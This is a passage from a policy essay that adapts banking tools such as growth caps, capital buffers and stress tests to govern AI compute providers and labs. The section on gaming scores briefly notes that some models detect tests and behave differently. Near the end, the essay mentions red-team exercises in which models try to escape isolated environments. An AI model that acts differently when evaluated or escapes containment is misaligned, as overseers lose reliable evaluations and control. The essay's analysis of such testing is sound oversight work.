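Some lending also moved outside the cap. Banks relabelled an unusual number of investor loans as owner-occupier loans, often because the borrower had moved in and now had a reason to tell the bank. Lenders outside APRA's rules expanded their housing loans more than twice as fast as the banks did, although they held less than 5% of the market in 2018. A compute provider could relabel customers just as easily if the cap covered only "new" or "large" ones.

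APRA always described the cap as temporary. In April 2018 it said that the cap had served its purpose, according to Westpac's *Charts a look at APRA's mortgage changes* (2018), and announced that more permanent lending standards would replace it (APRA, 2018). It began to lift the cap in July, one lender at a time. APRA told lenders that the cap would stay for those whose investor loans had grown at an annual rate above 10% over the previous six months, or whose boards could not vouch for their lending standards. A supervisor of compute could likewise release each provider from its cap once that provider's checks are adequate.

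Evidence from other countries fits the Australian case. *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven, 2017) covers 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and a range of measures, including limits on borrowing relative to income or home value. Credit, especially to households, grew more slowly where governments used such measures. The effect was weaker in open economies with developed financial systems, and borrowing from abroad tended to rise, probably because some borrowers were avoiding the rules. The compute market resembles those open economies, because a developer can rent chips in another country within minutes.

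*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) provides the best-known estimate of how much lending escapes regulation, though for capital requirements rather than caps. It found that when British regulators tightened these requirements, foreign banks' branches outside the rules lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction in lending by regulated banks. A similar figure for compute could understate the problem. If a cap turned away 900 applicants and 300 of them went to a provider with no cap, a third would have escaped it. But a malicious developer has more reason than most to keep looking, so nearly all of the dangerous applicants could be among the 300.

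### Whether caps protect incumbents

A cap on percentage growth favours companies that are already large. At 7.5% a quarter, the provider with 2,000 customers can add 150, but a new provider with 40 customers can add only three. The newcomer would need more than 13 years to reach 2,000 customers, even if it vetted every one perfectly. Something similar happened in Australia, where a few smaller lenders had gained about 1.5 percentage points of the investor market before the cap took hold. The cap stopped them from gaining more, and the largest banks' share rose. The effect faded once lending had slowed everywhere, and by 2018 some of the smaller lenders were gaining share again.

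The Diffusion Rule had the same bias. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could apply for what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls blanket permission to ship chips to most other countries, and those chips did not count against a country's quota. A cloud company with two million H100s could have put 7% of them, or 140,000, in a single middle-tier country. That is nearly three times the total that buyers without special approval could import into that country over three years. A company with 10,000 H100s could have put 700 there. Microsoft was likely to benefit from the rule, but its president, Brad Smith, criticised it in the Senate.

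Other caps fall mainly on large companies. The cap on Wells Fargo stopped it from growing but left its competitors free to expand. A limit on training runs restrains only the few developers who can afford to reach it. It also protects them from competition if they may keep selling models above the limit that they trained before it took effect, because nobody else can legally build a rival of the same size.

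Australia also tried a cap that did little harm to competition. From March 2017, APRA expected lenders to limit interest-only loans, on which the borrower doesn't yet repay the principal, to 30% of new lending. The share of new loans that were interest-only fell from almost 40% to around 15% in just over a year. A small bank could still grow as fast as it liked if it made enough ordinary loans, because the cap didn't limit its total lending. A similar cap for compute could let each provider admit, say, at most 10% of its new large customers before completing their full review. Providers of any size could then grow as fast as they could hire competent reviewers.

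## Setting buffers of testing, money, time and spare capacity

A buffer allows a developer or access provider to grow but requires it to hold a reserve in case something goes wrong, whereas a cap limits how fast it can grow. Banks hold extra capital as this kind of reserve. For a developer or access provider, the reserve could be completed safety tests, money, time before a release or unused chips, each of which would help with a different kind of problem.

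### How regulators set a bank's buffer

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it doesn't have to repay, mainly its owners' investment and past profits. A bank that has lent $100 million and owes $92 million has $8 million of capital. If borrowers default on $5 million, it can still pay everyone it owes. If it had owed $97 million, the same loss would have made it insolvent. Regulators set a minimum level of capital and add buffers that a bank may use up in bad times. They express both as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

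One of these buffers, the countercyclical buffer, rises and falls with lending across a whole country. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the international body that sets standards for bank supervisors, explains how to calculate a starting figure. The supervisor divides all credit to firms and households by the country's annual output (GDP), then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap. The guide figure is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% if it is 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

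buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit equals 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need another $1.25 billion of capital. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, but a cut takes effect immediately so that banks can keep lending in a crisis.

The Basel Committee expects supervisors to use judgement as well as the formula when setting the buffer, because the credit-to-GDP gap can mislead. For example, the gap widens when GDP falls, even if nobody has borrowed more. The measure includes credit from foreign and non-bank lenders, since banks can suffer from a boom they didn't cause. A measure of compute access would need to be equally broad, covering rented chips, API access and open-weight models. The Committee also considered raising the buffer when banks had few losses,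 but this worked poorly because losses are low in both mild and extreme booms. A few years without AI incidents would be just as hard to interpret.

### Whether the buffer works

The best evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many European countries cut the buffer. *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit* (Bedayo and Galán, 2024) studied 170 banks in 25 EU countries. The cut helped banks keep lending, especially those with little capital to spare, whose loan growth rose by up to 0.65 percentage points for about nine months. This estimate accounts for government spending and limits on dividends, which also affected lending at the time. Raising the buffer before the pandemic had reduced lending only briefly, and only at the banks with the least spare capital.

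Banks were much less willing to use buffers that regulators had not formally released. Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues found in *Capital buffers and lending in Covid-19 times* that banks close to their required level reduced lending relative to other banks rather than dip below it. Some of their borrowers couldn't find another lender and cut jobs. A supervisor who wants firms to use a reserve in an emergency should therefore announce clearly when they may use it.

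The buffer has done less to slow lending booms. *Buying insurance at low economic cost* (Behn, Forletta and Reghezza) found that increases in euro area capital buffers from 2021 to mid-2023 had no significant effect on the average bank's lending to firms. However, *Effect of the countercyclical capital buffer on firm loans* (Kerola and Norring, 2025) found that banks in Germany reduced lending to firms and charged more for new loans as soon as the supervisor announced an increase. This affected small and medium-sized firms but not large ones.

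Banks can also meet a higher requirement without lending less or raising capital. *Banks and capital requirements* (2026) shows that they buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. When a country raised its buffer by one percentage point, the uninsured share of a loan there fell by about 53 points. This may spread risk sensibly, but it also moves risk to the sellers of the swaps.

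The buffer's main purpose has always been to have capital ready for a downturn, and the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) calls slowing growth a "positive side benefit." A supervisor who mainly wanted to slow the growth of access to compute would have more reason to use a cap.

### Mehta's buffers for leading AI labs

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these rules to AI. Instead of holding capital, a lab would have to test its models, undergo independent audits and accept limits on what its models may do. The size of these requirements depends on three scores that Mehta calculates for each model.

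The first score, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

compute-at-risk = compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the effective amount of compute used in training. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that can take no actions, to 1, for the most autonomous system in the industry. Reach also runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely used model.

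Mehta's worked example is an imaginary research assistant that a leading lab trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and uses internally. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it can use many tools and work on long tasks but can't deploy code by itself. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a system that feeds code into the lab's products, so its reach is 0.15. The score is 3.15×10^25.

The lab has disclosed little about which tools the model can use, so its true autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta sets the requirement using these upper figures, which give a score of about 6.4×10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5×10^25, so the lab's secrecy alone puts the model there. A lab that wants lighter requirements therefore has a reason to disclose more.

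A second score measures the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by a weight for its independence from the lab and a weight for its access to the model. A team that can inspect the model's inner workings gets full weight for access, while one that can only send requests and read the answers gets 0.2.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
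|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The lab has logged 1,680 hours, but they count as only 588 weighted hours, 412 short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. It could make up the shortfall with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or with 412 from the government institute if it gave the institute full access, so the weighting gives labs an incentive to let independent testers in.

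A robustness score from 0 to 1 measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. The model in the example scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Because it has also had too little testing, the lab must remove its write access to the product system until an independent audit. The lab must also restrict the model's network access, stop adding users and tools, and arrange an outside evaluation.

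Mehta proposes a capability surge index in place of the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast total compute-at-risk is growing across the most important labs, how much models are improving on standard tests, and whether any model has crossed a preset danger threshold. Requirements would tighten during a surge and relax when progress slowed. As with the Basel guide, officials would still make the final decision but would have to explain it publicly.

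The index needs data from every major lab, so Mehta pairs the buffers with a reporting system. Labs and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government office, which would pass the reports to specialists in fields such as hacking and biology. The office could also notice when the same trick defeated safeguards at several labs, a pattern no single lab could see.

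All the thresholds and access weights are illustrative, and nobody has tried the scheme. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, partly because no American agency can currently require labs to report.

### Extending the buffers to newcomers

Mehta's scheme covers systems that leading labs use internally and deliberately spares small and open-source developers from heavy paperwork. Extending it to manage a rapid influx of new developers would require several changes.

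A supervisor would have to score newcomers in groups. If each of the 2,000 small medical-advice companies in the earlier example has 1,000 users, each company's reach is negligible on its own, but a flaw in the model they share could affect two million people. The supervisor should score that model once, using the combined reach of all the products built on it.

The access provider could hold the testing buffer for its customers. If 2,000 companies each tested the same model, they would mostly repeat one another's work. A model provider could test its API model thoroughly and publish the results, so that each customer would test only what it had added. For open-weight models, cloud companies that rent chips to developers could share the cost of a common test. This scheme would not cover developers who run a model on their own chips.

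The supervisor would also need a substitute for the credit-to-GDP gap. It could divide each provider's total weighted access by the number of people the provider employs to review customers and test models. The provider might have to do the normal amount of testing while this ratio was no more than 20% above its trend. Beyond that, the requirement would rise in a straight line, reaching 50% more than normal when the ratio was double its trend. At 60% above trend, the provider would have to do 25% more testing, or 1,250 weighted hours instead of 1,000.

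The trend would be hard to estimate. Credit statistics often go back decades, but a provider whose number of large customers has grown twelvefold in a year has no normal period to compare against. A long boom would also raise the trend until rapid growth looked ordinary. The supervisor could avoid this by using a fixed ratio, such as the highest ratio at which repeat reviews still found few mistakes in the provider's approvals.

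Providers could still pass the cost of the buffer on to small developers, who have the least bargaining power, by charging them more. German banks passed the cost of their buffer on to their smaller borrowers. The supervisor should watch the prices small developers pay as well as the number of tests.

### Gaming the scores

Banks have reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own calculation can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard formula's result. Mehta proposes similar protection for AI, with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach. Labs would publish their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both.

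A lab could still avoid the strictest tier by dividing one system into several. If the lab in the example split its research assistant into two copies, each with half the reach, each would score only about 3.2×10^25, although the total risk would be the same. Mehta partly deals with this by setting stricter requirements for labs with a large overall footprint. With thousands of small developers, a supervisor would have to combine the scores of companies that share an owner or a model.

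Test hours are easy to inflate, because a team can spend 500 hours repeating attacks that another team has already tried. Mehta suggests giving less credit for duplicated work, but somebody has to judge what counts as a duplicate. Developers can also inflate robustness scores by training a model on questions like those in the test. Some models can detect a test and behave differently during it. Independent testers would need to keep part of the test secret and change it often.

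Multiplying the three factors creates another loophole. A very capable model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so its score is near zero, but connecting it to the internet could take minutes. Mehta would set a minimum reach value for the most capable models and recalculate the score whenever a model's connections change.

### A score that falls while the danger stays the same

A more basic problem is that Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the current leaders. Suppose another lab releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader. The research assistant's autonomy score then falls from 0.70 to 0.35, although its capabilities haven't changed. Even with the cautious upper figures, its compute-at-risk drops from 6.4×10^25 to 3.2×10^25, and it leaves the strictest tier.

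The same flaw weakens the surge index. If every leading lab's systems became twice as autonomous in a year, with the same compute and reach, their relative scores would not change, so the index's main measure, compute-at-risk, would show no surge. The test results and danger thresholds in the index might still show one.

Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and a moving scale helps a supervisor decide which labs need the most attention. But it is a poor way to judge newcomers, who usually trail the leaders. Their scores could fall every year even as they gained abilities that were dangerous from the start. A supervisor could instead fix the scale to a particular system, such as the most autonomous one at the end of 2026, and allow later systems to score above 1. The research assistant would then stay at 0.70, and the new leader would score 2.

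Mehta acknowledges other limits of the comparison with banks. Accountants can check a bank's capital against its books and investors constantly reprice its risk, but an AI lab has no equivalent accounts of its abilities and no market prices the danger of a model. AI also changes within weeks or months, so a year's notice of higher requirements would be too long. The scores could make a supervisor feel safer than the evidence justifies, so Mehta wants them tested in exercises before anyone relies on them.

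### Reserves of money and insurance

Money is the closest match to a bank's buffer. A supervisor could make developers set aside a share of their revenue, with a larger share for riskier models. One version would require 1–3% for a specialised model whose answers a computer can mostly prove correct, 5–10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20–35% or more for a powerful model that nobody can properly verify. This would give developers a financial reason to build models that others can check, and investors would value a lab less if it had to set aside a lot of money for its models.

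However, revenue is a bad measure of possible damage. A developer with $1 million in revenue would hold at most $350,000 at the 35% rate, which would cover 0.7% of a $50 million accident. A large company that sold harmless customer-service chatbots might have to hold far more. The supervisor could instead require every developer to hold $50 million, but hardly any newcomer could afford it.

Insurance makes rare losses much cheaper to cover. Suppose each of 1,000 developers has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $50 million of damage. If each developer held enough reserves to cover its own accident, they would need $50 billion in total. An insurer would expect to pay for one accident a year, so it could charge each developer about $50,000 a year plus its own costs. An insurer with $250 million could pay for five accidents in a year, and if accidents were independent, the chance of more than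 five would be less than 0.1%.

That calculation fails if the developers share a model, because a single flaw could leave the insurer owing $50 billion in one year. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because nobody knows how likely an accident is. They might refuse to cover the worst cases, because they would need someone else to take on part of the risk. For ordinary accidents, though, an insurer would have its own reasons to inspect a developer before covering it.

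A premium also discourages risk more than a reserve of the same size, because the company gets the reserve back if nothing happens. The cloud company in the earlier example stood to earn $300,000 from a developer whose expected damage to others was $500,000. It would turn the developer away if it had to pay a $500,000 premium. If it only had to hold $500,000 in reserve, it would still take the developer, because financing the reserve at 8% would cost $40,000 a year. Neither the premium nor the reserve would help victims unless the law made somebody responsible for paying them.

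The greatest weakness of any financial buffer is that many AI harms aren't financial. A bank's capital replaces money the bank has lost, but money can't bring back a patient who died after bad advice or undo the release of a dangerous model. For these harms, a supervisor needs buffers that act before the damage, such as testing and time.

Money is more useful when a developer or provider goes bankrupt. The small cloud company that lost its largest customer would run out of cash in six months. Another $20 million in reserve would give its other customers a year to move. Regulators would have to let the company spend the reserve then, or it might shut down to avoid breaking the rule that requires it to hold one.

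### Time before an ability spreads

Waiting periods give people time to prepare for a new ability before many developers have it. For example, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can train inspectors. A supervisor could try to gain this time by delaying a model's training, use or release.

Support for having the option to slow AI development has grown inside the labs. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted governments to be able to slow development later, not to slow it immediately. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when developers in one country, or worldwide,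 build AI above a chosen level of ability.

In November, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and make the model's behaviour safer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

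Anthropic's training delay may have very little effect on the spread of dangerous abilities. In December the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone such abilities by a median of two to three days. A delay at one lab doesn't stop its competitors, and Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects in the meantime. The estimate comes from a model of future progress rather than from observation, but it is a reason not to count six weeks of delay as six weeks of preparation for everyone else.

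Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new leading model to help develop more capable ones, though safety and security work can start immediately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that outsiders can't verify either promise, because only Anthropic knows its original training date and decides which work counts as safety research. It still accepts that some delay took place, since the company disclosed one in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A supervisor could solve the problem by requiring labs to register planned dates in advance and give inspectors their computing records.

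Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading lab. A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of being the only American company to wait. It would do less about competition from foreign labs, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months on general tests.

A staged release gives selected users a model before everyone else. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches reports that Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. During that time the model searched for weaknesses in open-source software, but by late May Anthropic had reported only about 7% of the model's findings to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may have been false alarms, but the bottleneck still seems to have been people's capacity to check and repair software, which a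 longer wait doesn't increase by itself.

How long a lab should wait before releasing a model widely depends on how quickly defenders work and how soon other developers catch up. Suppose defenders need 120 days to repair their software, and an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will appear after 180 days. If the lab gives defenders its model immediately and everyone else gets it after 90 days, attackers have 30 days to exploit the remaining weaknesses. Waiting 120 days would close that gap, but waiting 200 days would add no further protection because the open-weight model would be available from day 180.

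A supervisor could apply the same idea to new customers without delaying a whole release. A provider might give established customers a new model immediately and newcomers 60 days later, which would leave time to spot misuse while fewer people had access. The wait would put honest startups at a disadvantage in a market where a two-month delay matters. The supervisor could limit that disadvantage by applying the wait only to models with a new dangerous ability and exempting newcomers who pass a full check.

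### Spare compute for outages

An outage can happen when growth is slow and every indicator looks normal. Bank regulators learned a similar lesson from the pandemic, which was not caused by excessive lending. Behn and colleagues explain that countries had built up too little of the countercyclical buffer beforehand because they were waiting for signs of a credit boom.

Many regulators now require some of the buffer in ordinary times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 countries and territories that have adopted or are introducing this approach, with normal rates from 0.5% to 2%. It also cites a Bank of England analysis that found British banks would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007, above the usual maximum of 2.5%, to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

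A cloud company can create a buffer by keeping some chips free at all times. If it has several data centres of equal size and wants to survive the loss of any one, the others must have room for the failed centre's work. With two data centres, each can run at no more than 50% of capacity. The limit rises to 80% with five and 90% with ten. Large providers can therefore protect themselves more cheaply than small ones.

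A company that keeps 10,000 H100s free when it could rent them out at $2 an hour each gives up about $175 million a year. A cloud company would therefore be tempted to use its spare chips too early, whereas banks in the pandemic were too reluctant to use their buffers. Before Microsoft's November outage, the company had moved extra traffic onto servers that were already short of capacity. A supervisor would need to check regularly that the reserve was still there.

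A provider could rent out its reserve capacity cheaply for work that can stop at short notice, such as research experiments, and take it back in an emergency. Large AI labs already have a reserve of this kind in their research chips. Anthropic spends far more on research and training than on serving customers, so pausing research could in principle free more than enough chips to replace those serving customers. This would work only if the research chips could run the same models and were in data centres that the outage hadn't reached.

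A small developer that rents all its compute has no research chips to redirect, so it has to buy backup from another provider. That provider may not be able to honor all its backup contracts at once. Suppose 50 developers each pay for the right to use 1,000 H100s in an emergency, and the provider keeps 10,000 free. That is enough if no more than ten developers need help at the same time. If all 50 normally use the same cloud and it fails, they will need 50,000. A supervisor should add up the chips promised from each reserve and use a severe scenario to work out how large the reserve must be.

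The provider also needs to decide in advance who gets the spare chips first. Otherwise the chips would probably go to whoever paid the most, and a hospital's prescription checker might have to wait behind an advertising company. The supervisor could require providers to reserve part of their spare capacity for essential services, including those that small developers run.

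## Running stress tests and planning for failure

The right size for a reserve depends on how bad an emergency it has to cover. Bank supervisors work this out with stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe but plausible scenario. The best-known test took place in the United States in early 2009, when investors no longer trusted the banks' accounts.

### The American bank test of 2009

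The test covered the 19 American banks with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), every bank had to use the same two scenarios. The baseline was the average of professional forecasts, and the adverse scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | Adverse, 2009 | Adverse, 2010 |
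|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP | −2.0% | +2.1% | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Officials thought, based on the record of past forecasts, that unemployment had about a 10% chance of being as high in 2010 as the adverse scenario assumed. They did not intend the scenario to be the worst case. By late April, while the test was still running, forecasters had raised their prediction for 2010 unemployment to 9.3%, which made the scenario less extreme.

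Each bank then estimated its losses and income for the two years. Officials gave the banks a typical range of losses for each kind of loan, such as 18–20% for credit cards in the adverse scenario, but a bank could use a figure outside the range if it had evidence for it. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks checking these estimates, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech by Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke (2009). The reviewers compared the banks with one another, ran their own statistical models and corrected assumptions that looked too optimistic.

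To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with capital above 6% of its risk-weighted assets in the adverse scenario. Common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, had to exceed 4%. For example, a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets might start with $50 billion of common equity, lose $80 billion and earn $45 billion. It would finish with $15 billion, or 1.5%, and need another $25 billion to reach 4%.

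The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion, including 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine banks passed. The other ten had been $185 billion short of capital at the end of 2008, but they had since raised or earned about $110 billion, so they still needed $75 billion. Bank of America alone needed $33.9 billion, according to *US banks require $74.6 billion in additional capital, stress tests reveal*.

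The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had promised to provide the money if private investors would not. By November the banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

### Why the test restored confidence

Bernanke explained that investors had lost confidence partly because they didn't know how large the banks' losses would be. If a bank has $60 billion of capital and investors think it could lose anything from $20 billion to $120 billion, they can't tell whether it is solvent. A credible estimate of $40–50 billion would reassure them, even though the loss is large.

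The government had already tried investing in banks that passed an ordinary check of their current health, but investors remained nervous. *Stress Tests and Policy* (Feldberg and Metrick, 2021) reports that observers generally think the stress test did much more to calm markets, because it gave a believable estimate of how much capital each bank might need. Share prices also moved unusually when the results came out, which suggests that investors learned something from them.

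In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study that Microsoft commissioned, Judge argues that officials were willing to run a rigorous stress test on banks because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise weak ones. Without that money, publishing that a bank had failed could have started a run on it.

The government was also guaranteeing banks' debts and lending to them on a huge scale, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the test. It is even harder to prove that regular stress tests prevent crises, because crises are rare and a quiet decade may just mean that no severe shock occurred. American banks' common equity rose from about 4.8% of their assets at the end of 2006 to 8.9% at the end of 2024, but stress tests and stricter capital rules both contributed to the rise. Feldberg and Metrick add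 that economists' estimates of the best level of capital range from 9% to 25%, and that strict tests may push risky lending into firms with less supervision.

An institution can also pass a stress test and then fail. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac easily passed official tests that relied on an outdated model, yet the government had to rescue them in 2008. Informa Connect points out that Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after interest rates rose, a danger the standard American scenario leaves out. Supervisors can reduce this problem by using several scenarios. They can also run a reverse stress test, in which they start from a disastrous result and look for what could cause it.

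### Lessons for testing AI

Microsoft asked experts in eight fields, including aviation and medicine, how their industries test for risk. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* places bank stress tests among the flexible methods that serve more to help officials understand a changing risk than to trigger enforcement. It recommends that AI tests have a clear purpose, standard methods and results that decision-makers can interpret.

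However, Judge's study describes a more forceful tool, in which a bank that does badly on a stress test usually has to build up capital by paying less to its shareholders. The history of bank testing supports binding consequences and suggests that the tester should be independent of both the industry and politicians. Microsoft rents out compute and sells API access, so it would face these tests and has an interest in lighter enforcement.

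Standard test methods can also conflict with the need to keep tests secret. Before 2008, sellers of mortgage securities paid credit rating agencies to rate securities that the agencies had helped design. Many received top ratings and later collapsed. An AI developer that pays its auditor and knows the test questions in advance could get an equally inflated result. Feldberg and Metrick warn that publishing a supervisor's models can also lead banks to make the same choices, making them more likely to fail together.

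A reasonable compromise for compute stress tests would be to publish the method and pass mark but keep the details of the scenario secret until the test begins. If providers knew the scenario would always be a failure in Virginia, for example, they might all put their backup chips in Texas.

Feldberg and Metrick suggest that supervisors focus their own tests on links between banks, because each bank knows its own business better than a supervisor does but can't see its rivals' books. Similarly, a cloud company knows how its own servers fail, but only a supervisor is likely to notice that 50 developers rely on the same backup.

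### Three scenarios for compute

Access providers and developers could all face the same three scenarios, each with a pass mark set in advance. The figures below are illustrative, and a supervisor would need to replace them after a trial run.

| Scenario | Data needed | Pass mark | Action after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large provider fails | Each provider's load and spare chips, and each essential customer's backup | All essential services resume within four hours | Providers hold more spare chips, or essential customers arrange a second supplier |
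| A dangerous ability becomes widely usable within weeks | The hardware it requires, and how quickly providers can block misuse and defenders can install fixes | Providers block 95% of test misuse within 48 hours, and essential services install fixes within 14 days | The provider stops admitting new customers until it passes a retest, and slow defenders get technical help |
| A large developer defaults | Contracts, debts, cash and the share of revenue from each customer | Every cloud company can serve its other customers for 12 months | The company raises cash or relies less on one customer |

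### A large provider fails

Suppose one provider carries 40% of all AI work and stops overnight. Its rivals carry the other 60% and can take on another 15 percentage points, so 25 points of work go unserved. The supervisor could share out the 15 available points in this order.

| Priority | Normal load | Served | Unserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services, such as hospitals and payments | 8 | 8 | 0 |
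| Services with customers waiting | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Work that can wait, such as research experiments | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 15 | 25 |

The middle group could do more work with its share of capacity by switching to a smaller model. If that model needs half as much compute, the group could do 14 points of work with seven points of capacity, and total unserved work would fall from 25 points to 18.

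Essential services seem to pass the test on these figures, but some of the spare capacity may not be available. If the rivals rent nine of their 15 spare points from the provider that failed, only six are left, two fewer than essential services need. A supervisor that asked each rival how much spare capacity it had, but not where the chips were, would miss this. Essential services would also fail the test if the chips were available but moving to them took a day.

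Closing a gap of two points is far cheaper than covering everyone. If one point of load needs 10,000 H100s, which would otherwise earn $2 an hour each, two more spare points cost about $350 million a year in lost rent. Serving all 40 points would take another 34 spare points and cost about $6 billion a year. The priority order avoids that larger expense, but it gives every customer a reason to claim to be essential. The supervisor should decide in advance which customers are essential and check that each of them has practised the move.

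### A dangerous ability spreads within weeks

The second scenario involves misuse rather than a technical failure. A new open-weight model lets people with little training break into a common type of hospital software, and instructions for using it begin to circulate. If 100 people can use it at first and the number doubles every four days, 800 people can use it after 12 days and 12,800 after 28. Responding 16 days later therefore means dealing with 16 times as many potential attackers.

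The supervisor could test providers with an unannounced drill. Its staff might open 200 accounts at each provider and send harmless requests that imitate the new kind of misuse. A provider that blocked 150 of those accounts within 48 hours would score 75%, fail, and have to stop admitting new customers until it did better. The supervisor should also send ordinary requests from the same kind of hospital software company, because a provider could otherwise pass by blocking everyone.

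The drill wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own computers. The only useful measure for that risk is how fast hospitals can install a fix. The supervisor could test this by releasing a harmless update and counting how many hospitals have installed it after 14 days. If half haven't, stricter checks on cloud customers won't fix that delay, and money for technicians would probably do more good.

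This is the hardest scenario to make realistic, because nobody knows which ability will appear next. A good result in a hacking drill is weak evidence that the same providers would recognise a new biological danger.

### A large developer defaults

The third scenario tests cloud companies that share a customer. Suppose three companies each have yearly revenue of $100 million, costs of $75 million and $10 million in cash. They get 20%, 40% and 60% of their revenue from the same developer, which goes bankrupt.

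If the supervisor tests each company alone, it might assume that the company can soon rent out some of its idle chips and recover 30% of the lost revenue. But all three companies would be looking for new customers at once, and the results would change if this drove prices down and they recovered only 10%.

| Share of revenue from the developer | Cash lasts, if tested alone | Cash lasts, if tested together |
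|---|---|---|
| 20% | No shortfall | No shortfall |
| 40% | 40 months | 11 months |
| 60% | 7 months | 4 months |

The second company passes the 12-month mark easily when tested alone and narrowly fails when tested with the others. It could pass by holding another $1 million in cash. The third would need another $19 million, so it would probably do better to find more customers.

The supervisor should then model how the losses would spread to the clouds' lenders and which lenders would fail, because a lender in trouble may cut off credit to clouds that never dealt with the developer. The supervisor would need the financial authorities' help with this second round, because a compute supervisor would have no right to see a private lender's books.

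### The nearest exercises so far

The Bank of England has come closest to running these tests. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it was simulating how AI agents might trade in financial markets, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. It wanted to know when agents would sell the same assets at the same time and deepen a market fall. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* adds that the Bank is studying whether designers could reduce this herding by giving the agents different goals. The Bank is also modelling a crash in AI asset prices, which is close to the default scenario.

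Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary inquiry that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable," according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that by October the Bank was considering a stress test of turmoil caused by AI.

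The Bank made firmer plans in November. Its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once.

These exercises focus on finance, so they may show whether a bank can survive without its AI supplier but not whether thousands of small developers could find another supplier. They could still help a compute supervisor learn which clouds the banks name as their backup.

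AI companies run narrower tests on themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to escape their isolated test environments and reach the internet. Outside researchers have also tested how well some labs monitor their own AI agents. These tests can expose a weakness at one lab, but they don't measure what would happen to its customers if the lab had to shut down.

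### Closing a bank or an access provider

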